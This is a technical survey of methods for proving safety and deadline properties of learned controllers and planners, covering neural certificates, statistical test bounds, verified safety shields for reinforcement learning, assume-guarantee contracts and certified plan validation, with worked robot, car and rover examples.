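A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. It only needs to be checked for how this number changes in a single step, so errors do not accumulate over a long run. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the certificate from the proof rule, which specifies the conditions the function must meet to establish a given property.

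To prove a safety property, the function must be negative in every unsafe state, and "the function is positive" must be an inductive invariant, true at the start and after every step. To prove progress, computer scientists use a ranking function, which decreases at every step until the program finishes.

A ranking function gives a deadline if it decreases by a fixed minimum amount. Suppose a controller has to bring a robot to a depot, and a function V has these properties:

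- V is at most 12 at the start.
- V is greater than zero until the robot arrives.
- V falls by at least 0.5 every 0.1 seconds until the robot arrives.

If the robot had not arrived after 24 steps, V would be at most 12 − 24 × 0.5 = 0, which contradicts the second property. The robot therefore arrives within 24 steps, or 2.4 seconds. V must fall by a fixed amount at each step, because if it only halved, it would go from 12 to 6 to 3 and never reach zero.

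Finding V is the hard part. Suppose the robot starts at most 0.6 metres from the depot, facing in any direction. Its controller turns it towards the depot at 150 degrees per second and then drives it forward at 0.5 metres per second. V can't just be ten times the distance to the depot in metres, because a robot that starts facing away first turns on the spot, and its distance doesn't change while it turns.

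The second attempt adds to V the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the depot, in degrees, divided by 30. V then falls by 0.5 per step, both when the robot turns, which reduces the angle by 15 degrees, and when it drives, which reduces the distance by 5 centimetres. The distance and angle terms are each at most 6 at the start, so V starts at 12 or less, as required.

For more complicated machines, a person may not find a suitable formula. Researchers then train a neural network to serve as V, and call it a neural certificate. Training and checking alternate in a loop:

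1. The learner, which is a training program, adjusts the network on a finite sample of states. It penalises every state in the sample at which the network breaks the proof rule.
2. A solver searches the whole set of states for one at which the network breaks the rule.
3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

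In the robot example, the solver would reject the first attempt by returning a state in which the robot faces away from the depot. Nobody has to trust the learner, because the solver rejects any incorrect certificate. The loop may never finish, but Abate reports that it works surprisingly well on many different problems. Some tools train the controller and its certificate together.

The 2.4 seconds could then serve as the time limit for one action in a longer task, provided that V is at most 12 in every state the robot can be in when the previous action ends.

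### What the solver has to know

The solver can search all states only if it has a complete mathematical model of the system. The model must determine what state can follow for every state and every command. For the robot above, the model includes the turning speed, the driving speed and the controller's formula.

If the real robot drives at 0.4 metres per second on a slippery floor, it may need 2.7 seconds, although the solver accepted the certificate for 2.4. An engineer who knows this can give the solver a speed range of 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second. V then falls by at least 0.4 per step, so the deadline becomes 30 steps, or 3 seconds. This is longer than necessary because the proof applies the slower rate to the turning as well.

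A controller that acts on images poses a more basic problem, because the model must also specify which images each state can produce. Abate treats AI modules as black boxes, known only from their inputs and outputs, and considers it very important to include them in such analyses.

Random disturbances also weaken the deadline guarantee. The usual certificate for a system with known probabilities is a supermartingale, a function that must not increase on average. Suppose such a function, V, is never negative and falls by at least 0.5 per step on average until the robot arrives. The average arrival time is then at most 2.4 seconds, but a single run may take much longer. The bound on the average alone implies only that at most one run in ten takes 24 seconds or more.

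When no complete model is available, one can drop the solver. Abate describes a method that uses the training samples themselves to bound how often the certificate will fail. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" means that the certificate may fail in a small proportion of cases, and "probably" means that there is a small chance the samples were misleading.

### Seven skills at 99 percent

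Engineers can get the same kind of guarantee for a skill that they can only test. Suppose they test a learned grasping skill 688 times from randomly chosen starting states, and it succeeds every time. If its true success rate were below 99 percent, the chance of 688 straight successes would be less than one in a thousand. They can therefore claim a success rate of at least 99 percent with 99.9 percent confidence.

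Suppose learned skills replace the can-clearing robot's seven actions, and each skill does its job within its time limit with probability at least 0.99 in the situations that arise during a delivery. The delivery can fail only if at least one skill fails, which has probability at most 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. The robot therefore delivers a can within the sum of the time limits with probability at least 0.93.

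The failures need not be independent. If each of the seven skills fails in exactly 1 percent of deliveries, the probability that all seven succeed in a delivery is 0.99^7, or about 0.932, when failures are independent. It is exactly 0.93 when no two skills fail in the same delivery, and 0.99 when all seven fail in the same deliveries, perhaps because of bad lighting.

The confidence levels combine in the same way. If each of the seven claims has 99.9 percent confidence, all of them are true with at least 99.3 percent confidence.

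Testing skills separately doesn't by itself save effort. To establish a 0.93 probability of success for the whole delivery with 99.9 percent confidence, engineers need 96 complete deliveries without a failure, or 672 uses of a skill. Testing the seven skills separately takes 688 tests each, or 4,816 in total. Even if engineers replace only one skill, testing it takes about as much work as 96 new deliveries. Separate tests become worthwhile when many tasks use the same skill, or when a proof can replace some of the tests.

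### Mixing tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* makes such replacements possible by giving every contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds, and a confidence level. The evidence can be simulated tests, a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, or an explicit assumption by the user. The tool computes a bound for the whole system and prints an assurance case, which lists the evidence behind each claim. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p1 and p2, both hold with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1. Applying this rule repeatedly to the seven skills also gives a lower bound of 0.93.

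The first case study is an automatic emergency brake. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings.

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Radar and laser are accurate in the conditions their makers specify | assumption |
| The middle reading is accurate if radar and laser are | proof |
| The middle reading is accurate in other conditions | simulated tests |
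| The controller brakes fully if the reported distance is too small | proof |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | assumption, with probability at least 0.99 |

The proof about the middle reading holds for any camera reading. If the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reads 20.3, the laser reads 19.8 and the camera reads 35, then the middle value is 20.3. A camera reading between 19.8 and 20.3 would be the middle value, and it would also be accurate.

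The conditions under which the makers guarantee both sensors hold in 35 percent of the simulated situations, so all the testing time can go into the other 65 percent. After eight hours, the tool had established that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59 percent, compared with 91.55 percent without the guarantees. Both results have 99.8 percent confidence. Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a higher bound than eight hours without them.

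The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, includes both safety and progress. The drone must never come too close to the wall or the floor, and it must approach either surface whenever it is far enough away, though with no deadline. Proofs and assumptions covered 53 percent of the situations. After eight hours of testing the rest, the bound was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for tests of the whole system.

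People took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the brake, but the programming assistant Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using Claude Code does not weaken the result, because the verification tool generates the statements to prove and Lean checks each proof.

The numbers depend on assumptions that the tool does not test. They also apply only to the simulated system, as *ScenicProver* acknowledges. In both case studies, the simulated sensors report the true value plus a random error. The camera represents a learned component, but the study contains no trained perception network. The results therefore show how to combine evidence, but not how hard it would be to obtain good evidence about a real network.

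### A planner that chooses among learned skills

In the examples so far, the track or a fixed program determines which skill comes next. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, also compute the planner that makes this choice. Their agent has to cross a building full of moving adversaries. The engineers have a map of the rooms, but only a simulator of what happens inside each room.

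Each direction has its own low-level policy, trained to leave the current room safely through the exit on that side. Whenever the agent enters a room, the planner chooses the next exit. Its choice may depend on the door the agent came in through, since a policy that works from one door may fail from another.

Delgrange and colleagues reduce planning to a small problem whose states are the doors and whose actions are the exits. Its size depends on the map, not on the contents of the rooms. For each entrance and exit, the planner needs a measure of how well the policy performs. They use a discounted value, in which a success after n steps counts as 0.99^n and a failure as zero. If the agent crosses two rooms in three steps each, the values multiply to 0.99^6, the same as for a single six-step journey.

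A discounted value rewards speed but doesn't express a deadline. A value of 0.24 could mean that the agent always succeeds after about 142 steps, or that it succeeds at once in 24 percent of runs and fails in the rest.

The simulator can't supply exact values, so training also produces a latent model, a much smaller finite model of the rooms. Delgrange and colleagues calculate values in this model and bound how far they can be from the true ones. The bound depends on the transition loss, which measures how much the model's predictions of the next state differ from what happens in the simulator. The loss is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for completely wrong ones. About 15,000 sampled steps are enough to bound the loss from above with a margin of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence.

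The bound on the error in the value is the loss times the average length of a training episode, divided by 1 − 0.99. In the experiments, the loss was between 0.32 and 0.78, so the bound would be at least 32 even for episodes of a single step. The values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem, though correct, guarantees nothing useful about these agents.

A useful bound would need far better models. Limiting the error to 0.1 with 100-step episodes would require a loss of at most 0.00001. Confirming such a loss with the same method would take about 15 billion sampled steps.

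The measured results are more encouraging. Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, where the agent receives images. The table shows some of their results.

| Environment | Runs that succeed | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
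| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 47 adversaries, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies for each environment and reused them without change when they added rooms or adversaries. A single network trained on the whole 9-room grid struggled to learn the task. The latent model predicted the values well in Doom, but its predictions in the grid world were too high, in one case by a factor of several hundred. Delgrange and colleagues still call these predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the measured value and the success rate, but that range is so wide that falling within it is weak evidence of accuracy.

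The paper contrasts its method with CLAPS, an earlier method that trains each low-level policy together with a supermartingale. CLAPS gives a different kind of guarantee and needs to know the system's transitions, whereas the paper's method needs only a simulator.

### Starting states that nobody tested

A success rate from tests is an average over the starting states in those tests. Suppose a skill is tested from positions all over a room and fails 1 percent of the time. All the failures may come from a small area near one door, which contains 2 percent of the starting positions and where the skill fails half the time. If the previous skill always brings the robot in through that door, this skill will fail in half of its uses. The calculation that gave 0.93 for seven skills is then invalid, because it assumes that each skill succeeds with probability 0.99.

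If no starting state is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. Here the robot always starts in an area that contained one fiftieth of the test positions, so k is 50 and the failure rate is at most 50 percent. If the robot starts in states that never occurred in the tests, no such k exists, and the tests put no bound on the failure rate from those states.

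Delgrange and colleagues face this problem because they train each policy separately, from starting positions that differ from those the planner later produces. Their theorem for the whole system therefore assumes that training covers every state the agent can visit repeatedly in use. Under this assumption, the theorem bounds the error with a constant K, but it proves only that K exists. In the experiments, adversaries also move between rooms, which makes it harder to cover all combinations in training.

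*ScenicProver*'s rule for combining two contracts requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs. The tool is meant to let engineers retest only the components they have changed, but a new component can change the situations in which the others operate. For example, a more cautious speed controller might keep a car in heavy rain for longer, where the camera makes more errors. The camera's old test results would then no longer apply, although a proof covering all inputs still would.

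The proofs by Ivanov and colleagues cover every state in a starting region, so they don't rely on averages, but they guarantee nothing outside that region. The region is only about 10 centimetres wide, so pushing the car 10 centimetres to the side as it enters a turn moves it out of the region. The car may still get round the corner, but the proof no longer applies to that turn or any later one until the car is back in a starting region.

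A runtime monitor could check before each skill whether the machine is in the right region. For a box-shaped region, this takes only a few comparisons if the monitor knows the state. The racing car's controller receives only laser distances, so a monitor would first have to estimate the car's position, direction and speed. The region allows less than half a degree of variation in direction, so even a small estimation error could make the check wrong.

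## Learned policies restricted by a verified filter (2017–2026)

Engineers who retrain one of the simulated racing car's networks may have to repeat its long proofs. Another approach puts a smaller program, called a shield, between the network and the machine to block every action that could lead to a violation of the safety property. Only the shield then needs a proof, based on a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave.

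Researchers had already proposed shields for ordinary control programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to policies, the rules for picking actions that a system learns by trial and error. A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the policy and replace only the unsafe actions it picks. Both kinds also work during training, when the policy still tries many bad actions.

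The shield's rely condition includes no assumptions about the policy, so a policy with random network weights is as safe as a well-trained one, though less useful. Engineers can replace one with the other without a new proof.

### Where the robot can still stop

A filter has to block more than the actions that cause a violation immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it gets there.

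Suppose a learned policy drives a robot towards the edge of a table divided into squares. The robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, the policy picks a new speed, at most 1 higher or lower than the old one, and the robot moves that many squares. The table is slippery, so a moving robot may slide one square further. The robot must never go over the edge.

At speed 3 with four free squares ahead, the robot can brake to speed 2 and stay on the table for now. But if it slides, it has only one free square left, and at the next step even braking to speed 1 may carry it two squares. A computer can find all such hopeless states by working backwards:

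1. Mark every state in which the robot is over the edge.
2. Mark every state in which each available speed might lead to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with up to two free squares, and speed 2 with up to one.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The second pass adds speed 3 with three or four free squares, and the third adds nothing.

The unmarked states form the winning region. The name comes from game theory, because the calculation treats the robot and the slippery table as opponents and assumes that the table always makes the worst move. From every state in the winning region, at least one speed keeps the robot in the region, whether it slides or not. The shield permits exactly these speeds:

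| New speed | Free squares needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 |

A robot moving at speed 2 with six free squares may stay at 2 or slow to 1, but not accelerate. With four free squares, it must brake. "The robot is in the winning region" is an inductive invariant, so the proof covers runs of any length.

The model needs to include only what affects safety. For example, this table of speeds would be the same if the robot also had to sort cans by colour.

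### What the model has to include

Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, but it need not be exact. Suppose the real robot sometimes slides two extra squares, which the model omits. At speed 3 with five free squares, which the shield considers safe, the robot brakes to speed 2 and may travel four squares. With one free square left, it brakes to speed 1 and may travel three, going over the edge even though the shield worked as designed.

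A more cautious model makes the robot less useful. If the model assumes that a moving robot could slide any distance, the shield never allows a robot at rest to start moving.

The shield also needs the robot's speed and its distance from the edge. If a learned network estimates these from images, the safety proof depends on an assumption about perception, which raises the same difficulties already described for monitors.

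### When waiting is a move

The robot on the slippery table acts once per step, but many real controllers can act at any moment, and a time limit can pass while they do nothing. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes shields from timed automata. In the resulting game, waiting is a move, and a player can lose by waiting too long.

One rule in the light switch example is that the light, once on, must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 units of time. The shield normally copies each output of the switch. If the switch outputs "off" after half a unit, the shield blocks that output and takes control.

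A missing output is harder to handle. When the light has been on for 5 units, any further delay violates the rule, so the shield can't wait for the switch to act. It may then turn the light off itself, even if the switch was about to do so. Bloem and colleagues call this a last-chance action.

After an error, a shield of this kind may keep control indefinitely. Bloem and colleagues therefore extended the method to guarantee that, for specified kinds of fault, the shield returns control within a given time. This deadline does not apply to the machine's task. They tested timed shields on a platoon of cars while the controller was learning and afterwards.

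Delayed information also leaves less time to intervene. Suppose a robot drives towards an edge at 0.5 metres per second and needs 10 centimetres to stop. With perfect information, the shield can delay braking until the edge is 10 centimetres away. If the information may be up to 0.1 seconds old, the robot could be 5 centimetres closer to the edge than reported, so the shield must brake at a reported distance of 15 centimetres.

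In the slippery-table game, a delay means the shield must account for several possible states. Suppose the last report is one step old and shows the robot at speed 2 with seven free squares. If the robot has held that speed since, it now has five free squares, or four if it slid. Holding speed 2 requires five, so the shield allows only braking, even though the robot may have enough room. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) computes shields that stay safe under such delays and presents two strategies for minimizing their interventions. It leaves continuous-time games to future work.

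*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes delay-resilient shields in more detail. The game includes the worst possible delay, and the calculation gives the longest delay under which each state still counts as safe. Tests in the driving simulator Carla covered collisions with pedestrians and between cars at intersections.

### One shield per car

The time needed to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model, so a single shield for many machines soon becomes impractical. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each machine.

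Their main example is a platoon of cars, numbered from back to front. The model's environment controls the front car, and a learned policy controls each of the others. Each policy receives its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and once a second it chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

If each car must guarantee this for the gap ahead without any assumptions, no shield exists for a car that has another behind it. The car behind might hit it and bring both to a standstill, and the car in front could then no longer control the gap ahead of it. The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

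Let φ1 to φn be the safety properties of n agents (machines with their own policies). For each agent i, the rule requires a shield that guarantees φi assuming φ1 to φi−1 hold, so agent 1 assumes nothing about the others. If the shields always leave at least one combination of actions, together they guarantee all n properties. This extends the one-way parallel rule of Dongol and Hayes to a chain, and it avoids circular reasoning because no agent relies on a later one.

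The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the shields already reflect the division of responsibility.

| Case | One shield for everything | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps below 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% done | 6.5 s |
| 3 cars, gaps below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 s |
| 10 cars, gaps below 200 m | out of reach | 6.5 s |
| Chemical plant with 10 units | infeasible | less than 1 s |

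The times for separate shields don't grow with the number of cars because all the controlled cars can use copies of the same shield.

People have to supply the properties φ1 to φn, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". The properties follow directly from the overall requirement for the platoon but take more thought for the plant. The plant's overall requirement is that no storage tank overflows and that the two units supplying consumers never run empty. Those two units can't be kept from running empty if the units feeding them run dry, so someone has to add the requirement that no unit runs empty.

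The shields also help with starting states that nobody tested. Because the shields prevent cars from being hit from behind, each car's policy doesn't depend on the cars behind it. Engineers can therefore train the policies from front to back, fixing each before training the next. Brorholt and colleagues prove that each policy then encounters the same distribution of situations in training as in use, as long as the dependencies between agents form no cycle.

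In the ten-car platoon, where the cost is the sum of the gaps, this method reached a cost of 26,435, compared with about 72,000 for random choices among the safe actions. MAPPO, an established method for training several agents, reached 16,854 without shields, but its best policy drove very close to the car ahead, risking a crash. In the chemical plant, the shielded policies had the lower cost, 172 compared with 291.

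### Promises that depend on each other

A shield that must keep an agent safe for every possible action by the other agents can block useful cooperation. Suppose two robots meet at a passage that fits only one at a time. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may ever enter. If one is guaranteed to wait, the other can go through.

A chain can handle this case, because robot 2 needs no promise in return. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also allow promises that depend on each other. Their contract gives each agent one obligation, and each agent may assume that all the others meet theirs. A program certifies the whole contract in two checks:

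- The obligations together imply the overall safety property.
- The starting state lies in a winning region where each agent has its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of listed actions leads back into the region.

The mutual dependence is harmless, as in Abadi and Lamport's safe example, because all the obligations are safety properties and the second check rules out a first violation.

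People no longer have to supply the promises either, because the program tries combinations of short formulas and keeps the contracts it can certify. It certified 22 of 12,001 contracts for a three-car platoon, and 390 of 4,097 for a game in which agents collect food together. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts and increasingly uses those that bring the team the highest reward. All of these contracts are safe, so a poor choice can reduce the team's reward but not its safety.

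Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with three runs per setting. In three of the tasks, no ordinary set of separate shields can enforce the chosen safety property. In the tasks where ordinary shields were usable, contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a team with one shared controller.

This method gives up much of the saving in computation because it calculates the winning region over the states of the entire environment, combined with the states of one automaton per obligation. The agents act separately after training, but certification still faces state explosion. The platoon in this study has speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20, while Brorholt and colleagues use speeds from −10 to 20 and gaps below 200.

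### Contracts for recurring progress

The contracts so far contain only safety properties. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity (1)", is a restricted form of linear temporal logic that can also express a kind of progress. A GR(1) formula has the form "if the environment meets certain conditions, the system meets certain others". On each side, some conditions must hold at the start, some at every step, and some infinitely often, meaning that however long a run has lasted, they will hold again. For example, if the road is clear infinitely often, the car moves infinitely often.

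*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) presents algorithms for combining such contracts. The algorithms can derive the contract that a module inside a larger system must satisfy, though the paper doesn't build shields. Its example is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor commands a speed based on the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows that command to within 0.5 metres per second.

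Combining the contracts reveals a conflict that isn't stated in either one. The vehicle's contract doesn't allow speed commands below 2 metres per second, but the supervisor may give such a command if the road counts as clear and the obstacle is 15 to 20 metres away. The computed contract therefore adds an assumption that the road counts as clear only when the obstacle is at least 20 metres away.

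The algorithms can also work out the contract of a missing module. Suppose engineers have the vehicle and a target for the whole system, but no supervisor. To meet the target, the car must always stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle over the next second, and must move at 1.5 metres per second or more infinitely often while the road is clear. If the obstacle is d metres away, the speed may be at most d − 1. The vehicle may go 0.5 faster than commanded, so the command may be at most d − 1.5. It may also go 0.5 slower, so the supervisor must command at least 2 infinitely often.

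If a learned policy replaced the supervisor, a shield could enforce the upper limit, because that limit applies to each command separately. But no single command violates the requirement to move infinitely often, so a shield would never have to intervene at any particular moment.

The calculation for this example takes about a second, but the running time rises steeply with the number of internal variables that the algorithm must remove from the combined contract. In one family of test problems, it grew from 0.06 seconds for two such variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes. The result can also be weaker than the exact answer, which may not be expressible in GR(1). When Narter and colleagues added a third module to predict the distance to the obstacle, the combined contract no longer contained any guarantee of recurring progress.

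"Infinitely often" sets no deadline, so a car that moves once a year satisfies it. This version of GR(1) can express a deadline in steps as a condition that holds at every step, for example that the car moves within three steps of the road becoming clear. But each additional step adds another copy of every variable to the calculation, so a sixty-second deadline at ten steps per second would need about 600 copies.

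### Safe by standing still

The robot on the slippery table can satisfy its shield forever by staying at speed 0. A shield can also force an agent to do nothing useful. In one task that Adalat and colleagues use, two helpers hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The ordinary shields have to allow for a helper leaving its plate, so they keep the runner out of the doorways. This keeps the team safe but prevents the runner from reaching the goal.

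Alshiekh and colleagues limit this problem by requiring a shield to block only actions that could endanger safety. The shield therefore never blocks a policy that reaches the goal and is safe in every case the model includes. This keeps progress possible, but the policy still has to learn how to reach the goal, and training it with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will get there or meet a deadline.

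Agents with separate shields can make more progress when they have contracts. In the task with the doors, the contract requires the helpers to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may enter the doorways. However, a runner that never sets off also satisfies this contract.

Some safety properties require a machine to move. In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, if a car stands still 50 metres behind one moving at 20 metres per second, the gap exceeds the 200-metre limit after 7.5 seconds, so the rear car's shield has to make it follow in time. But if the front car stops permanently, all the others are allowed to stop too.

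For a deadline on the task itself, one can add a clock to the state and count a missed deadline as a violation. Suppose the robot on the slippery table starts at rest with ten free squares ahead and has to get within two squares of the edge. If it never slides, the fastest run that the shield permits takes five steps, leaving nine, seven, five, three and then two free squares. Sliding never makes the fastest safe run longer.

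The policy can waste two steps if the deadline is seven, but if the deadline is five, the shield blocks standing still at the start because that leads out of the winning region. The shield now guarantees arrival by the deadline for any policy, because it always leaves only actions after which the robot can still arrive in time. The shield in Bloem and colleagues' light switch example works the same way, since it can turn the light off by the time limit if the switch does not.

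Such a shield takes more computation, because the calculation has to cover each state at every clock reading. It also requires a stronger assumption about the environment. If people may stand in the robot's way for as long as they like, there is no winning region for any deadline, so no shield exists. The model must therefore limit how long people can block the robot, just as the proof for the can-clearing robot relied on the assumption that people leave certain cans alone.

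Keeping the robot on the table requires no such limit, as long as the people don't push it. Engineers could therefore use nested conditions, as Burns and colleagues do for the sluice gate. The shield would enforce both the deadline and the edge rule while people stay within the limit, and only the edge rule if they exceed it.

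## Learned planners whose plans are checked (2018–2026)

A shield checks a learned policy's actions one at a time while the machine is running. If a planner instead commits to several actions in advance, a separate program can check the whole plan before the machine moves. The check doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so the planner can be a trained network.

### Timed plans

A timed plan is a list of actions, each with a start time and a duration. Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use the example of robots that carry blocks between rooms. Here are two of the robots' actions, with times in minutes:

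| Action | Duration | Must hold at the start | Must hold throughout | Becomes true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from room 1 to room 2 | 2 to 5 | robot idle and in room 1, a door connects the rooms | door open | robot idle and in room 2 |
| Close the door | 3 | robot idle, door open | robot in the room | robot idle, door closed |

An action can also have conditions that must hold at its end, though these two have none. Some effects occur at the start of an action. For example, the door stops counting as open as soon as a robot begins to close it. A plan is therefore invalid if one robot moves through the doorway from minute 0 to minute 4 and another starts closing the door at minute 3.

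A plan is valid if all these conditions hold at the right times, every duration is within its range, and the goal holds after the last action. Events that interfere with each other must also be a minimum time apart. Otherwise, two robots could start picking up the same block at the same moment, while it is still available to both, and both would end up holding it.

A program called a validator goes through the plan's events in order of time and keeps track of which facts are true. A plan of ten actions has twenty events, the start and end of each action, so this takes at most twenty steps. The planner's task is much harder, because ten actions can start in more than 3.6 million orders, even before it chooses their times. Verifying the planner itself would require a proof that it answers every planning problem correctly, and a trained network has no program text from which to prove this.

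Validators can contain errors too, so researchers have used proof assistants to prove some of them correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich did this in 2018 for plans without durations, and Abdulaziz and Koller did it in 2022 for timed plans. But a correct validator doesn't guarantee that the planner will ever produce a valid plan. The validator also relies on the description of the actions, including their durations.

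### A drive of eight to twelve minutes

Suppose a rover has to drive to a hill and then transmit data to a satellite for 9 minutes. The drive takes between 8 and 12 minutes, and the satellite is in view from minute 10 to minute 20. In an ordinary timed plan, the planner may pick any drive duration between 8 and 12 minutes. It could plan to drive for 10 minutes and transmit from minute 10.5 to minute 19.5, and a validator would accept this plan.

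The real rover can't choose how long the drive takes. Even if it starts transmitting as soon as possible, the plan fails whenever the drive takes longer than 11 minutes. After an 8-minute drive, the rover waits for the satellite until minute 10 and finishes at minute 19. After an 11-minute drive, it finishes exactly at minute 20. If all drive times from 8 to 12 minutes are equally likely, the plan fails in one run out of four.

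Changing the transmission's start time doesn't help. It would have to start after minute 12 to allow for the slowest drive, but by minute 11 to finish in time. The rover would have to set off a little more than a minute earlier.

Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Aware Mission Planning*, look for plans that work however the machine behaves. They describe the machine and its surroundings, which they call the platform, as a timed automaton. The start and end of each planned action are commands to the platform. Between commands, the platform can take internal steps at times that the planner doesn't control. A solution must meet three conditions:

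- The plan is valid in the planner's own model.
- The plan is executable, meaning that the platform can carry out each command at the planned time, whatever its internal steps have been so far.
- The plan is safe, meaning that no run of the platform that follows the plan reaches a forbidden state before the plan ends.

If the platform model makes the rover's arrival an internal step that can occur as late as minute 12, the plan is not executable, because the rover may still be driving when the command to transmit comes at minute 10.5.

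In the paper's example, a factory has to perform two work steps. After each step, a component is hot and must cool for 10 time units, or for 2 if the plan includes a cooling action. The platform can enter a forbidden state once 50 time units have passed since the process started.

| Plan (process starts at 0) | Result |
|---|---|
| work 1–21, work 22–42 | not executable, because the component is still hot at 22 |
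| work 1–21, work 32–52 | not safe, because the second step ends after 50 |
| work 1–21, cooling 22–24, work 25–45 | executable and safe |

The cooling action changes nothing in the planner's model, so a planner that ignored the platform would have no reason to include it.

Panjkovic and colleagues tried two ways of finding such plans. The first gives a solver a single formula stating that a plan exists for which every run of the platform is acceptable. The second alternates between a planner and a checker. The planner proposes an order of events and leaves their exact times open. The checker then looks for the shortest beginning of this order that no choice of times can make both executable and safe, and the planner avoids every plan with that beginning. With four hours per problem, the single formula solved 87 problems and the alternating method solved 130.

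Both methods examine only platform runs of limited length, for example up to twice as many steps as the plan has events. If the real platform can take more internal steps than this, the checker may miss a violation. Raising the limit takes much more computation. On a set of problems about a rover that sends messages, the alternating method solved 44 with a limit of twice the plan's length and only 13 with a limit of five times its length.

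### Plans that match what the machine does

Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues removed this limit in a follow-up, *Generalizing Platform-Aware Mission Planning for Infinite-State Timed Transition Systems*. They also allowed safety rules to compare the planner's facts with the platform's. This comparison matters for progress, because an executable plan proves only that the goal becomes true in the planner's model.

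In the example, a truck must take two packages from position 0 to position 200. In the planner's model, any drive of 100 to 500 time units gets the truck to its destination. In the platform model, the distance is the driving time divided by the weight. The empty truck weighs 1 and each package adds 1. If the truck drives for 200 time units with one package, the planner's model places it at 200, but the platform model places it at 100. A rule that the two positions must match when the truck unloads excludes this plan.

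The published solution carries one package at a time. Each loaded trip takes 400 units, the empty trip back takes 200, and the plan ends at time 1010. Under the same rules, the truck could load both packages, drive 300 units to position 100 and another 300 to position 200, and finish unloading at time 609. The method may return either plan because it requires a safe plan but does not optimize for speed. Delivery by time 700 is guaranteed only if the problem includes that deadline, in which case a solution would meet it in every run of the platform model.

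This version uses a model checker. When the checker finds a run that violates a rule, the method removes every choice of times that allows the same sequence of steps, then checks again. It stops when none of the remaining choices allows a violation, or when no choices remain and the planner has to try something else. Panjkovic and colleagues prove that any plan the method returns is a solution, but not that the method will find a solution if one exists.

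The new method solved 94 problems across seven sets. The two older methods solved 59 and 79 with a limit of twice the plan's length, but some of the plans they returned were wrong because the limit was too low. When Panjkovic and colleagues worked out the correct limits by hand, the older methods solved 1 and 3.

The planner in these experiments is a conventional search program. A learned planner could replace it, but it would have to avoid plan beginnings that have already been rejected, or it might keep proposing the same bad plan forever.

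### When the planner reports that there is no plan

A planner can also report that a problem has no solution. The operators may then cancel the mission or relax a safety limit, so an error here can be as harmful as a bad plan. A validator can check a plan by stepping through it, but the claim that no plan exists covers every possible plan, so the planner has to supply a certificate, which is evidence that a simple checker can confirm.

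The certificate can be short. For the rover that can't set off early, it consists of two facts, that the transmission must start after minute 12 and that it must start by minute 11. But a certificate has to rule out every order and timing of the actions, and Wang and Abdulaziz explain that its length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem unless a widely doubted conjecture about computation is true.

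Their design lets unverified programs do the search and verified ones do the checking:

1. A translator turns the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which can reach a goal state if the problem has a plan.
2. An ordinary model checker, which nobody has verified, finds that the network can't reach the goal state and produces a certificate.
3. A verified checker, which Wimmer and von Mutius published in 2020, confirms the certificate.

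Such a certificate works like an inductive invariant. It describes a set of states that includes the starting state but not the goal, and no step leads out of the set. If an error in the model checker produces a bad certificate, the verified checker will reject it.

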